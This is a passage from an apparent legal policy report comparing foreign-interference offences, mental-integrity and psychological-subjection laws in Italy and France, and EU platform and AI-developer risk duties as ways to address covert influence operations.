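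### Covert, deceptive and surreptitious conduct elsewhere

Australia, Canada and New Zealand have similar offences. Australia created its offence in 2018, Canada amended its secrets legislation in 2024, and New Zealand changed its Crimes Act in 2025.

| Country | Conduct | Link to a foreign state | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A crime, coercion or misrepresentation | For or on behalf of a foreign power, or intended to benefit one | 14 years |
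| Australia | Covert or deceptive conduct, threats of serious harm, or demands with menaces | On behalf of, in collaboration with, or directed, funded or supervised by a foreign principal | 20 years if intentional, 15 if reckless |
| Canada (political interference) | Surreptitious or deceptive conduct | At the direction of, or in association with, a foreign entity | Life |
| New Zealand | Covert, deceptive, coercive or corruptive conduct | For or on behalf of a foreign power | 14 years |

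Conduct has to create a false impression to be "deceptive", but it only has to be hidden to be "covert" or "surreptitious", so the last two words can cover someone who secretly lobbies for a foreign government using honest arguments. The three laws are wider in this respect than the British one, under which a prosecutor would have to show that the lobbyist's silence amounted to a misrepresentation. But the British offence is wider in that it covers volunteers who have no contact with any foreign state.

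Australia's first foreign interference conviction shows how much the word "covert" can include. In 2020, Di Sanh Duong, a local politician, arranged a donation to a Melbourne hospital and presented it to a federal minister, Alan Tudge. According to The Nightly's *Foreign interference*, the donation was handed over as a novelty cheque at a media event. But Duong hid his purpose and his dealings with Chinese officials who hoped to cultivate Tudge as a possible future prime minister. A jury convicted Duong in December 2023 of preparing or planning an act of foreign interference, although no one had asked Tudge for a favour.

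British prosecutors have no equivalent charge of preparing foreign interference. They could argue that Duong misrepresented the purpose of the gift as part of a longer course of conduct, but Hall doubts that the offence covers cultivating a politician for an advantage nobody has yet identified.

### The EU's category and its sanctions

The EU has no general offence of foreign interference. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, uses the category of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). It defines this as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that threatens, or could harm, a society's values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The people behind it may or may not work for a state, and they may use proxies.

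Analysts designed the category to help governments recognise and compare operations, so it doesn't matter much that "manipulative" has no further definition or that a campaign could qualify without breaking any law. Both points matter more once a government attaches penalties to the category.

In October 2024, the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers meet, created a sanctions regime against Russia's destabilising activities abroad. The Council can list people and organisations for taking part in information manipulation, among other grounds. It can then freeze their assets in the EU, forbid anyone there to give them money, and ban individuals from entering. The regime is useful against operators in Russia, whom European police cannot arrest.

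EU sanctions can also affect commentators. In December 2025 the Council listed Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel whom it accused of acting as a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda. The Council didn't need a criminal conviction, or even an allegation of a crime. People on the list can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which require a sufficiently solid factual basis. But in 2022 the General Court upheld the EU's suspension of RT France, a Russian state-funded channel, and found the restriction on its freedom of expression proportionate. A person can therefore lose access to a bank account for conduct that would not support a prosecution, which seems hard to reconcile with legal certainty.

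### Non-intervention between states

International law applies a parallel rule to states themselves, the principle of non-intervention. It forbids a state to intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that coercion is the defining element of prohibited intervention. The case concerned American support for armed rebels, where the coercion was obvious.

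On the traditional view, disinformation isn't coercive, because a voter who believes a lie still chooses how to vote, and because states have always spread propaganda about one another. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential account of how international law applies to cyber operations, accordingly distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism and propaganda.

The opposing argument is that a choice based on deception isn't free either. In the speech, Hall refers to a 2020 article by the legal scholar Steven Wheatley on the meaning of coercion, and raises the issue of whether misrepresentation might be coercive because, like violence, it damages a person's free and informed choice. But if any material lie about politics is coercive, the coercion requirement excludes very little. There is a stronger case for treating false instructions about when or where to vote as coercive, since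 they can prevent people from voting at all. Jens Ohlin, an American law professor, argued in 2017 that coercion was a poor fit for Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election, and that the better objection was that it violated Americans' right to self-determination.

A government that wants to accuse another state of unlawful intervention has to settle this dispute. It must also attribute the operation to that state, and an intention to benefit the state isn't enough to establish attribution. A British prosecutor can avoid the dispute because section 15 lists misrepresentation separately from coercion.

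### Charges and convictions

By December 2025, British prosecutors had charged ten people under the National Security Act and won convictions against four, according to the Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats* (2025). None of the convictions was for foreign interference.

A jury considered the offence in 2026, in the trial of Bill Yuen, the office manager of Hong Kong's trade office in London, and Peter Wai, a Border Force officer. Wai had searched a confidential Home Office database for a woman whose former employer in Hong Kong accused her of fraud. People working for Wai secretly filmed her and her son. In April 2024 the two men met a group from Hong Kong at the airport, and Wai travelled with the group to her flat in Yorkshire. They spent two days trying to get her to open the door, partly by deceit. She had already left, and the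 security services had installed covert equipment in the flat.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS secures convictions in Hong Kong unlawful surveillance case* records that the jury convicted both men of assisting a foreign intelligence service but couldn't agree on foreign interference. Prosecutors then dropped the undecided charge. *UK court jails 2 Hongkongers tied to trade office* (Mok, 2026) reports that the court sentenced Yuen to eight years and Wai to ten, and that the jury had also convicted Wai of misconduct in public office. The intelligence offence is simpler to prove because the prosecutor doesn't have to show an interference effect. The prosecutor only has to show that the defendant's conduct was likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service with its activities in the UK, and that the defendant knew or reasonably should have known this.

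The prosecution did not have to prove psychological harm, but the judge considered it at sentencing. Cheema Grubb (2026), in *R v Yuen and Wai Sentencing Remarks*, described the woman and her son as anxious, isolated and sleeping badly. A Chinese activist the men had made enquiries about was taking medication for her mental health. The judge accepted that the men had contributed to the victims' fear and distress but would not attribute these conditions entirely to them, and found the harm "real and significant, but not at the highest level". Because the definition of the offence leaves out harm, the question of what caused it is left to sentencing, where the judge can treat it as a matter of degree.

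Australian police charged a man and a woman with reckless foreign interference in February 2026. The Australian Federal Police (2026) allege that the pair worked under the direction of a Chinese public security bureau to covertly gather information about a Buddhist group in Canberra.

All these cases concern surveillance, intimidation or the cultivation of a politician. No one appears to have been convicted of foreign interference in the UK as of late 2026, and no court there has decided whether running a network of synthetic personas amounts to the offence.

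### Changes in 2026

Parliament had not changed the definition of an interference effect by August 2026, according to the revised text of the *National Security Act 2023*. The government has instead sought a way to act against whole organisations. In *Legislation to Address State-Based Security Threats to the United Kingdom* (2025), Hall recommended a power similar to the one for banning terrorist groups, and the Home Office took up the idea in 2026.

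The resulting bill allows the Home Secretary to designate bodies engaged in state threat activity. According to the official factsheet on the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill creates offences of supporting or assisting a designated body or obtaining material benefits from one. If the Home Secretary designated a foreign troll farm, a British agency that knowingly took its money might commit an offence without deceiving anybody. This would make prosecution even easier, but the offence would be defined even less by what happens to an audience.

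A separate Representation of the People Bill would tighten the rules on political donations. In *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*, Reed (2026) justified further action by pointing to Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament whom a British court jailed in November 2025 for taking bribes to make statements favourable to Russia. Prosecutors needed only ordinary bribery law to convict him.

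### Journalists, think tanks and campaigners

Hall's main concern about section 13 is how much legitimate activity can satisfy all three elements. For example, a charity with funding from a foreign government might send a reporter undercover to expose a corrupt British official. The reporter would be misrepresenting their identity, intending to affect how the official performs public functions, and using foreign money provided for the purpose. The Act has no public interest defence.

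Campaigners without foreign funding are also at risk, because an intention to benefit a foreign power is common. Anyone who wants Britain to send arms to Ukraine, for example, intends to benefit the Ukrainian government. They commit no offence if they campaign openly and honestly, but Hall calls the margin between lawful campaigning and an offence potentially "wafer-thin". Political campaigners often use selective statistics, which a reasonable person might consider misleading, and marketers routinely use fake reviews and accounts posing as satisfied customers.

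The government has replied that journalists can take legal advice, and that free speech protections either don't apply to work for a foreign power or are outweighed by national security. Hall finds this unconvincing, partly because news organisations are short of money. A better safeguard is that the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution. In Hall's experience of terrorism law, prosecutors generally use their discretion well, and juries are sensible.

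But the Attorney General's consent doesn't control arrests, searches or the seizure of a reporter's notes. It also gives little comfort to an editor who wants legal certainty, because it means only that prosecutors will probably be reasonable. Hall fears that newspaper editors and think tank trustees will become more cautious than the law requires. Investigators may also treat nationality or ethnicity as grounds for suspicion, as critics said of the China Initiative, an American programme against Chinese espionage.

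Hall recommended no change to section 13 because he considered it too new. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) names Rupert Jones, a former judge, as Hall's successor, so Jones will have to assess whether these fears were justified.

### Domestic operators

The most serious objection to this approach is that it does not cover most of the people who run influence operations. A domestic party could use the same personas and messages on the same voters, and section 13 would not apply. British election law would do little to stop this, because it prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct but permits most other lies in a campaign. Some jurisdictions do restrict election deepfakes regardless of who makes them.

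LKM would escape liability unless investigators could link its unknown client to a foreign state, since an agency that writes for opposing sides may not itself intend to benefit any state. The operators who cloned an Iranian activist would probably escape liability under the British offence too, even if their targets lived in London, because a movement in exile isn't a foreign power unless it governs something. Australia's broader term "foreign principal" includes foreign political organisations, so an Australian prosecutor might have a case.

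Someone who confides in a clone of a friend loses the same privacy and control whether the operator works for a ministry, an opposition movement or an advertising agency. Hall discusses the reverse case, in which hackers leak true information about a candidate. Voters learn something relevant, and the only harm Hall can identify is the undesirable presence of the foreign state.

Defenders can reply that the foreign link keeps the offence out of domestic politics, where a government could use it against its opponents. This is a strong reason to keep a 14-year offence away from ordinary campaigning, but a weaker one for leaving domestic operators entirely unregulated, since a legislature could use fines or disclosure rules against a hidden network of fake accounts.

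Another reply is that domestic politicians, unlike foreign governments, answer to voters. But voters can hold politicians accountable only if they know who is responsible, which synthetic personas are meant to hide. Requiring a foreign link also gives states a reason to conceal their involvement by hiring local agencies. The British Act can apply to such an agency if it knew or ought to have known about the state's involvement, but investigators have no case if they cannot trace the money.

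The distinction between foreign and domestic operators is especially hard to apply online. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with foreign interference as a priority, but this duty doesn't cover disinformation without a foreign connection. Few companies can tell the two apart. Hall expects that platforms may ignore the foreign element and remove coordinated fake accounts under their own rules.

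## Protecting the mind against interference and subjection

The cloned Iranian activist's contacts would have a case under the British offence only if a foreign power was behind the clone, and under the EU's ban only if they were likely to suffer significant harm. Some legal scholars think the law should protect them anyway, because somebody interfered with their minds without their consent. The law already protects bodies this way, since a stranger who touches you without permission can commit an offence even if the touch doesn't hurt.

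Some scholars want the law to recognise mental integrity, a person's protected interest in not having their mind interfered with, whether or not illness results. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) compare this with interference with the body, using the example of an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a little sterile saline. The injection has no noticeable effect, but the intruder has clearly done something worse than enter the bedroom. It is wrong because it interferes with the body, so nobody has to prove an injury.

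If legislators treated minds the same way, a prosecutor could win a case against an influence operation without showing that anyone fell ill or that a foreign state paid for it. Treating minds this way is difficult because people influence one another's minds all the time, usually without asking permission.

### The argument from bodies to minds

"Crimes Against Minds", a 2014 article by Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, is the best-known version of the argument, and Douglas and Forsberg quote it at length. Bublitz and Merkel find it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. Existing law protects the mind only piecemeal. Fraud law covers lies told for gain, the law on threats covers some kinds of fear, and English assault law covers psychological harm only if it amounts to a recognisable psychiatric illness. Someone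 who secretly alters another person's desires or decisions, without taking their money or making them ill, may commit no offence.

Bublitz and Merkel would fill this gap with a right to mental self-determination, which includes freedom from severe interference by the state or other people. Their examples include a restaurant that adds an appetite stimulant to its drinks, an online shop that uses subliminal images, and someone who covertly changes a patient's brain activity through an implanted electrode. The victims might never notice the interference, and the restaurant's customers might even enjoy their meal.

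Douglas and Forsberg find three arguments in this and similar work, one of which appeals to intuition. Suppose a well-meaning barista slips a mild antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks sad, and another slips a mild asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who is wheezing. Both drugs interfere with the body about equally, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain this. It would also explain why it is wrong to hypnotise people against their will, even though hypnosis hardly affects the body.

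Another argument for a right over the mind rests on consistency with the right to bodily integrity. People usually defend the bodily right by saying that we own ourselves, or that we need to control our own lives. These reasons support a right over the mind at least as well, and many philosophers consider the mind more central to the self than the body. Anyone who accepts the bodily right for these reasons needs another reason to reject the mental one.

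The last argument uses new technology mainly to answer objections. Transcranial magnetic stimulation changes brain activity with a magnetic field and could probably work without contact. If your housemate secretly used it at night to relieve the pain in your leg, the law on bodily integrity would hardly apply. This example counters the possible objections that the mind needs no protection because outsiders can't control it, and that the law on touching already covers the cases that matter. Brain imaging might eventually help with another possible objection, that courts can't detect changes in a mental state.

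Douglas and Forsberg develop these arguments but write that they are "not at all convinced" that the arguments succeed. The argument from technology does little for the victims of influence operations, which use words and pictures. A brain scan can't show which of several hundred posts changed a reader's mind. The intuitions are also clearest for drugs and hypnosis, which leave the victim little chance to resist. The argument from consistency applies better to a synthetic persona, because it depends on people's control over their own lives, not on how someone takes it away.

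### Which influences would count

Bublitz and Merkel classify influences by how they reach the mind. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electrode, acts on the brain without passing through the person's own perception and thinking. An indirect intervention reaches the person through the senses, and their own psychological processes respond to it. People generally have more control over indirect influences. Bublitz and Merkel outline a criminal offence for severe interventions. Broadly, it treats direct ones as wrong unless the person consents, and leaves most indirect ones legal, partly to protect free speech. Subliminal images are a borderline case because they enter through the eyes but give the viewer no chance to assess them.

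Everything an influence operation publishes affects people indirectly, so the distinction between direct and indirect influence gives people the least protection against the methods such operations use. To cover synthetic personas, a drafter would have to say which indirect influences are wrongful, which again requires drawing the disputed line between manipulation and persuasion.

On the most demanding view, only giving people reasons is fully permissible, and any other attempt to change a mind needs consent or some justification. The operator of a synthetic persona such as the "nurse in Leeds" therefore acts wrongly, because the persona gives readers a false reason to trust what they read. But shops that play relaxing music and the designers of most campaign posters also act wrongly by this standard.

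A defender can reply that the law may ignore small interferences with the mind, as it ignores people who brush against each other in a crowd. Douglas and Forsberg similarly argue that if I wave my hand near your arm and the hairs quiver, I haven't infringed your right to bodily integrity, because the effect is too slight. The method also matters, since a spiked drink that makes you retch infringes the right but a disgusting story with the same effect doesn't.

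They admit that the scope of a mental right would be immensely difficult to specify. On a broad reading, it might cover a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level, a computer game that keeps people playing with random rewards, or an endless social media feed. They leave open how significant an influence must be and which methods count, which is reasonable in philosophy, but a legislator creating a criminal offence has to decide both.

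### Rights that already protect the mind

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. It doesn't make manipulating another person a crime.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. In *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002), a case about assisted suicide, the European Court of Human Rights held that private life includes a person's physical and psychological integrity. The Court sometimes requires states to protect people from one another as well as from officials. In *X and Y v the Netherlands* (1985), it found a violation because Dutch law offered no effective criminal remedy to a girl with a mental disability whom a man had sexually abused. A lawyer could argue that states must also criminalise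 severe manipulation, but applying the ruling to a network of fake accounts would extend it far beyond the sexual abuse in that case.

Freedom of thought has a stronger legal status. Article 9 of the Convention and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights let governments restrict how people express their beliefs in some circumstances, but never what they think. According to Douglas and Forsberg, the lawyer Susie Alegre argued in 2017 that this freedom includes a right "not to have one's thoughts or opinions manipulated", and that it covers trivial thoughts as well as serious beliefs. Other scholars read it more narrowly, as a protection against brainwashing and indoctrination by the state. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, submitted a report on freedom of thought to the General Assembly. It proposed four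 elements of the right, one of which is freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts, though that wording leaves open which alterations are impermissible.

Because freedom of thought is absolute, no government could excuse manipulation by citing a good cause such as public health. Courts are therefore unlikely to extend this freedom to everyday influence, since they would have to condemn every instance. Article 8 is probably a better basis for a law on influence operations, because a court can weigh a person's psychological integrity against other people's freedom of expression. These rights only support or limit legislation, so a parliament still has to write the offence, as those of Italy and France have tried to do.

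### Italy's offence of *plagio*

Article 603 of Italy's penal code of 1930 punished anyone who subjected a person to their own power "so as to reduce them to a total state of subjection". The penalty was five to fifteen years in prison. The article called this crime *plagio*, from the Roman *plagium*, which meant seizing a free person or somebody else's slave. (The poet Martial applied the word to stolen verses, which is why English has "plagiarism".)

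Earlier Italian laws had used the word "plagio" for physical enslavement or abduction. The 1930 code dealt with slavery in a separate article, so Article 603 had to mean something else, but it was unclear what. Most members of the parliamentary commission that examined the draft considered Article 603 too vague and voted to merge the two articles, but the justice minister kept them separate.

Prosecutions were very rare for decades, and all ended in acquittal. In 1961 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held that the crime consisted of a psychological relationship. It depended on the victim's state of mind, and the way the victim lived was only circumstantial evidence.

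A court in Rome applied this interpretation in July 1968, when it convicted Aldo Braibanti, a writer and former member of the wartime resistance, of subjugating two young men. Braibanti was gay, and many Italians saw the trial as a punishment for homosexuality, which was not a crime in Italy. One of the young men testified that he had not been under Braibanti's control. The court sentenced Braibanti to nine years in prison. An appeal court shortened the sentence but upheld the conviction, describing the victim of *plagio* as an automaton without critical faculty. The Court of Cassation confirmed the conviction in 1971, and nobody else was ever convicted of the offence.

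In a case against Emilio Grasso, a Catholic priest, the investigating judge doubted that Article 603 was constitutional and referred it to the Corte costituzionale, which struck it down in *Sentenza 96/1981* (1981).

The judgment relied on Article 25 of the Italian constitution, the basis of legal certainty in Italian criminal law. According to the Corte costituzionale, a criminal statute must be understandable to people and must describe something whose existence courts can verify by the science and experience of the day. A clearly worded offence would therefore still be invalid if it punished something imaginary.

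Article 603 failed this test. Nobody knew which acts could bring a person into total psychological subjection, whether that state would last once the acts stopped, or how to recognise it. No court had ever found a case of it. The judges who convicted Braibanti had accepted an "almost" complete suppression of the victim's freedom, although the article required total subjection.

The judges of the Corte costituzionale accepted that one person can become highly dependent on another, as happens between lovers, or between priests and believers, teachers and pupils, or doctors and patients. The question was how to tell persuasion, which leaves people able to refuse, from suggestion, which supposedly does not. They considered three ways to do it and rejected them all:

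- Intensity: everyone is suggestible to some extent, and no one can measure the point at which influence stops a person from exercising their own will.
- Content: the person may already have been inclined to accept what they heard.
- Results: a court will tend to find suggestion when the person ends up living in a way that society considers deviant.

The last danger was the most serious, because any love affair, religious faith or political commitment could become a crime if a court disapproved of it. Braibanti's conviction looks like an example.

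Defenders of Article 603 had some good arguments. The government's lawyers said that people must be free to form their thoughts before they can express them. They argued that someone who speaks only to cut a listener off from every other source of ideas attacks that freedom and can't claim the protection of free speech. Lawyers for the alleged victims suggested defining subjection by its outward effect, based on whether the victim could still have independent relationships with other people. The judges replied that nothing in the article supported such a narrow reading, and that isolation proves little without a reliable test of the person's inner state.

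A new statute could still make isolation a separate element, which relatives and friends could testify to. This would help against an abusive guru but rarely against an influence operation, which can mislead people who still read newspapers and see their friends.

Because the Corte costituzionale found Article 603 too indefinite, it did not decide whether the article also violated freedom of expression. So the judgment rules out an offence against the mind only if no court could verify its central term.

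### France's two offences

French legislators considered creating an offence of "mental manipulation" in 2001, amid public concern about cults after the deaths in the Order of the Solar Temple in the 1990s. They dropped the proposal because they couldn't define the offence without restricting personal freedom too much, according to the *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2023) of the Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on draft laws.

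They chose instead to punish people who take advantage of somebody in a state of psychological subjection. In French law this means that pressure or certain techniques have altered the person's judgement. Under Article 223-15-2 of the penal code, as it stood from 2001 to 2024, the prosecutor had to prove that:

- The victim was in a state of subjection as a result of serious or repeated pressure, or of techniques capable of altering their judgement.
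- The accused fraudulently abused that state.
- The abuse led the victim to do something, or fail to do something, with seriously harmful consequences for them.

In 2013 an appeal court in Bordeaux sentenced Thierry Tilly to ten years in prison for this offence and other crimes. He had convinced eleven members of one family that a conspiracy threatened them, and they had given up their property and savings. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, on the 2024 bill mentions 878 recorded cases between 2016 and 2022, with 1,065 victims. The figures don't show how many cases led to convictions. In February 2016 the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, held that the offence's wording was clear enough for judges to apply without arbitrariness.

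The government still thought the offence too narrow. In its *Projet de loi visant à renforcer la lutte contre les dérives sectaires* (2023), it said that the French anti-cult agency had received 4,020 reports in 2021, 86% more than in 2015. Many of the new gurus sold health, diet or personal development advice online instead of religion. Some followers fell ill or lost contact with their families without doing anything specific that a prosecutor could call a harmful act, and courts didn't always accept illness or isolation as enough. Victims could get compensation for the consequences of what they had done, but not always for lasting psychological damage.

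Parliament responded with *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024), which moved the rules on subjection to a new Article 223-15-3 and made it an offence to create the state, even if nobody then exploits it. The new offence has four elements:

- Conduct: placing a person in a state of psychological or physical subjection, or keeping them in it.
- Means: serious or repeated pressure, or techniques capable of altering the person's judgement.
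- Result: a serious deterioration in the person's physical or mental health, or an act or omission that seriously harms them.
- Mental element: the article doesn't mention one, so the general rule of the French penal code applies, and the prosecutor must prove intention.

The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the victim is a minor or particularly vulnerable, if the offender leads a group whose activities create or exploit subjection, or if the offender acts online or through a digital medium. If at least two of these circumstances apply, the maximum is seven years and €1 million. The same maximum applies to members of such a group who commit the offence as an organised gang. A victim's subjection also increases the penalties for murder, torture, violence and fraud if the offender knew about it.

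The upper house, the Sénat, opposed the new offence throughout. Its members thought the problem required more staff and equipment for investigators, not longer sentences, and that harassment law already covered it. They also objected to punishing people for creating a state of mind instead of for the harm that follows. This objection is only partly fair, because the new offence still requires serious harm. In March 2024 a Sénat committee rejected the whole bill because it thought the criminal provisions would add nothing real, but the Assemblée nationale had the final vote.

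The Assemblée nationale report also considers people who submit to a guru willingly. It compares the offence with the duty to wear a seat belt and with a 1995 ruling that let mayors ban dwarf-throwing even though the person thrown had agreed. These comparisons go too far, since they could justify protecting adults from any belief the state considers bad for them. The report's better argument is that the victim's consent is doubtful if the offender's techniques produced it.

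The Conseil d'Etat advised that the new offence met the requirement of legal certainty. The Conseil constitutionnel, which can strike down legislation before it takes effect, issued its decision on 7 May 2024. The published text shows that the decision removed only Article 2, so the subjection offence became law. The version adopted by the Assemblée nationale indicates that Article 2 concerned local crime-prevention councils. No French court appears to have published a judgment applying the subjection offence by late 2026.

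### Whether the French wording avoids the Italian problem

The French offence is easier to defend than *plagio*, mainly because it requires more than subjection. The offender must have used pressure or a technique, whereas the Italian article covered any conduct. The offence also requires serious harm, which courts can check, for example by having a doctor examine the victim's health or an accountant trace a transfer of savings. A charismatic friend whose influence merely leads someone to hold unpopular beliefs therefore commits no crime. The French article also does not require "total" subjection, so judges have no need to stretch its wording.

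But the central term, subjection, is no clearer. The French article defines it by its causes and consequences without describing the state itself. A judge must decide whether a technique was capable of altering someone's judgement, but a good argument can also do that. The Italian judges' doubts about separating persuasion from suggestion therefore apply almost unchanged to this part of the French offence.

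Psychiatry offers some help. The Assemblée nationale's report sets out nine criteria by Philippe-Jean Parquet, a professor of psychiatry, who considers a person to be under a cult's mental hold if at least five are present. They include an imposed break with earlier behaviour and relationships, gradually placing one's whole life at another person's disposal, a loss of critical sense, and an inability to take in other people's opinions. Relatives can testify to the broken relationships, but it is much harder to establish whether someone has lost their freedom of choice. Several of the criteria would also fit a novice entering a monastery or a new recruit to a radical party.

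The harm element also lets courts apply their own values. A judge may consider it seriously harmful for a woman to give her savings to a healer, but not to a cathedral. The risk that worried the Italian judges therefore remains, though the French offence limits it to cases where something has gone badly wrong in the victim's life.

The 2024 offence depends more than its predecessor on whether subjection existed. When the Cour de cassation approved the wording in 2016, prosecutors also had to prove that the accused had fraudulently abused the victim's condition, which they could do with ordinary evidence such as letters asking for money. Prosecutors who rely on the new offence no longer need such evidence. A Swiss commission's 1999 proposal would have gone further, punishing repeated and systematic acts aimed at impairing someone's capacity for autonomous judgement, apparently without requiring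 any harm. Prosecutors would have had to prove that aim, but not that the acts had affected the victim's mind.

### From one relationship to a mass campaign

The Italian and French offences assume a relationship between people, such as a guru and a follower. The Conseil d'Etat objected to the breadth of the French government's first draft of the 2024 offence. The government then limited it to the "direct" exercise of pressure or techniques. By "direct" it meant acts aimed at an identified person, not general and impersonal statements such as posts on a social network.

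In February 2024 the Assemblée nationale deleted the word "direct". Brigitte Liso, the bill's rapporteur there, explained that the older offence did not contain the word, and that keeping it would have given the article two different definitions of subjection. The deletion therefore looks like a technical correction rather than a decision to cover mass communication. The Assemblée's earlier report had also based the limit on the words "a person", which are still in the article. A court would probably still require an identified victim, but this requirement is now less clear from the text.

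Under that interpretation, LKM, the French agency behind the fake news websites, didn't commit the offence. Its articles weren't aimed at particular people, and reading a slanted article doesn't put anyone in a state of subjection.

AI makes the assumption behind this limit less reliable, because a mass campaign can now consist of thousands of private conversations. If a synthetic persona befriended lonely people, turned them against their families and persuaded them to stop taking essential medicine, its operator could well be guilty under Article 223-15-3 and face the higher penalty for acting online. The number of victims would make no difference in principle, but a prosecutor would have to prove subjection, serious harm and the link between them for each person, as in a case about one guru.

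Few influence operations try to take control of a person's life. They aim to change a vote, get a post shared or increase distrust a little, none of which requires subjection. Here, as under the AI Act, a changed vote is also unlikely to count as serious harm to the voter.

The cloned activist's contacts show the difference between deception and subjection. They were identifiable people, and talking politics with an impostor could have had serious consequences for them. But nobody had weakened their judgement; they reasoned normally from a false belief about who was writing to them. A general right to mental integrity might cover them, but the French offence almost certainly would not.

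A swarm of personas that torments a journalist comes closer to subjection. The victim is identified, the pressure is repeated, and the journalist may become ill or give up work. It is still doubtful whether someone who stops writing out of fear is in a state of subjection, since fear can be a sound reason to stop. French harassment law, which also covers coordinated attacks by several people, fits this case better, as the Sénat's argument about overlapping offences would suggest.

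A civil claim is another possibility, and Douglas and Forsberg leave open whether civil or criminal law should protect mental integrity. Courts can accept a less precise standard when the outcome is compensation or an order to stop rather than prison. But people can't sue unless they know somebody has interfered with them, and the activist's contacts apparently didn't know. An individual right also does little about damage spread thinly across a population.

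French law can act on a larger scale in one way. Liso reports that the 2024 law added both offences to the list of crimes whose spread internet providers and hosting companies must help to combat. A company can look for one operator approaching thousands of people, a pattern no single victim could see. But its moderators would have to recognise subjection from messages alone, without a psychiatrist, the victim's relatives or a trial.

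## Putting duties on platforms and AI developers instead of defining manipulation

French law relies on hosting companies to recognise psychological subjection from the outside. The European Union instead requires large platforms and AI developers to work out how their products could damage elections, public debate or people's mental well-being, and then reduce the risk. A regulator has to show only that a company assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, not that a particular message manipulated a particular person.

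Companies are also better placed than prosecutors to notice an influence operation. A platform's staff can check whether hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts share a device or post on the same schedule. They can act without knowing who the operator is, which matters in cases like LKM's, where nobody identified the client. Harm to many people can count as a risk to an election even if each person is harmed too little to sue. Because a company that gets its assessment wrong faces a fine rather than prison, legislators can use vaguer wording than they could in a criminal offence.

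### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act doesn't define manipulation, but it needs a definition less than a criminal statute would, because the article covers only what a platform builds, such as menus, buttons and badges, and not what users post. The article also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, including many of the tricks websites use to sell things or get consent to tracking.

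A platform's interface can help an influence operation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once shown an account to be authentic. The Commission considered this deceptive under Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, and X has challenged the fine in court. A bought tick makes a synthetic persona more credible, but the Commission didn't have to identify a persona that had used one. *Investigation*, an inquiry by the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, found that platforms still use manipulative designs despite Article 25.

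Articles 34 and 35 matter more for influence operations. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and took effect for the first 19 services in August 2023. Article 34 requires each company to assess, at least once a year, the risks from the design and use of its service. These risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. A message can add to either risk without being false, foreign or illegal.

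Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. According to the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, the company must publish its assessment, its measures and an outside auditor's report, though it may cut confidential passages. Approved researchers can ask for internal data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

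The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend measures for elections. Many depend on how accounts behave or who controls them, such as rules against botnets, fake engagement and the impersonation of candidates, and labels on government-controlled accounts. A platform can enforce these without judging anybody's opinions. Others require judging content, such as the recommendation that platforms consider limiting the amplification of "deceptive, false or misleading" AI content about elections. Moderators therefore still have to decide what misleads people, even though legislators avoided defining manipulation.

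The duties also largely don't apply to private conversations, because the Act doesn't treat a messaging service as a platform unless it distributes content to the public. They would do little about an operator who impersonated an activist and wrote to the activist's contacts one by one. The company that made the AI system may be the only one able to notice, as Anthropic did in the Iranian case.

### The code of practice for AI developers

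The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' advanced capabilities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

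The code describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". It involves using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to influence either a large part of the public or a few people whose decisions have serious consequences. The drafters were particularly concerned about long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

This is much wider than the AI Act's own ban on manipulative techniques, since it includes beliefs and doesn't require significant harm to anyone. It would make a poor criminal offence. An honest election campaign also uses persuasion to change the beliefs of a large population, so a conviction would depend entirely on the undefined word "distortion". The wording works better as a description of a risk, because a developer who reads it too broadly only runs more tests than necessary. Even so, the wording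 may not cover the cloned activist's contacts, because they were not a large population.

A signatory has to:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could contribute to manipulation, and gather evidence from outside the company.
2. Test the model, using methods at least as effective as those available to the people likely to misuse it.
3. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.
4. Set measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
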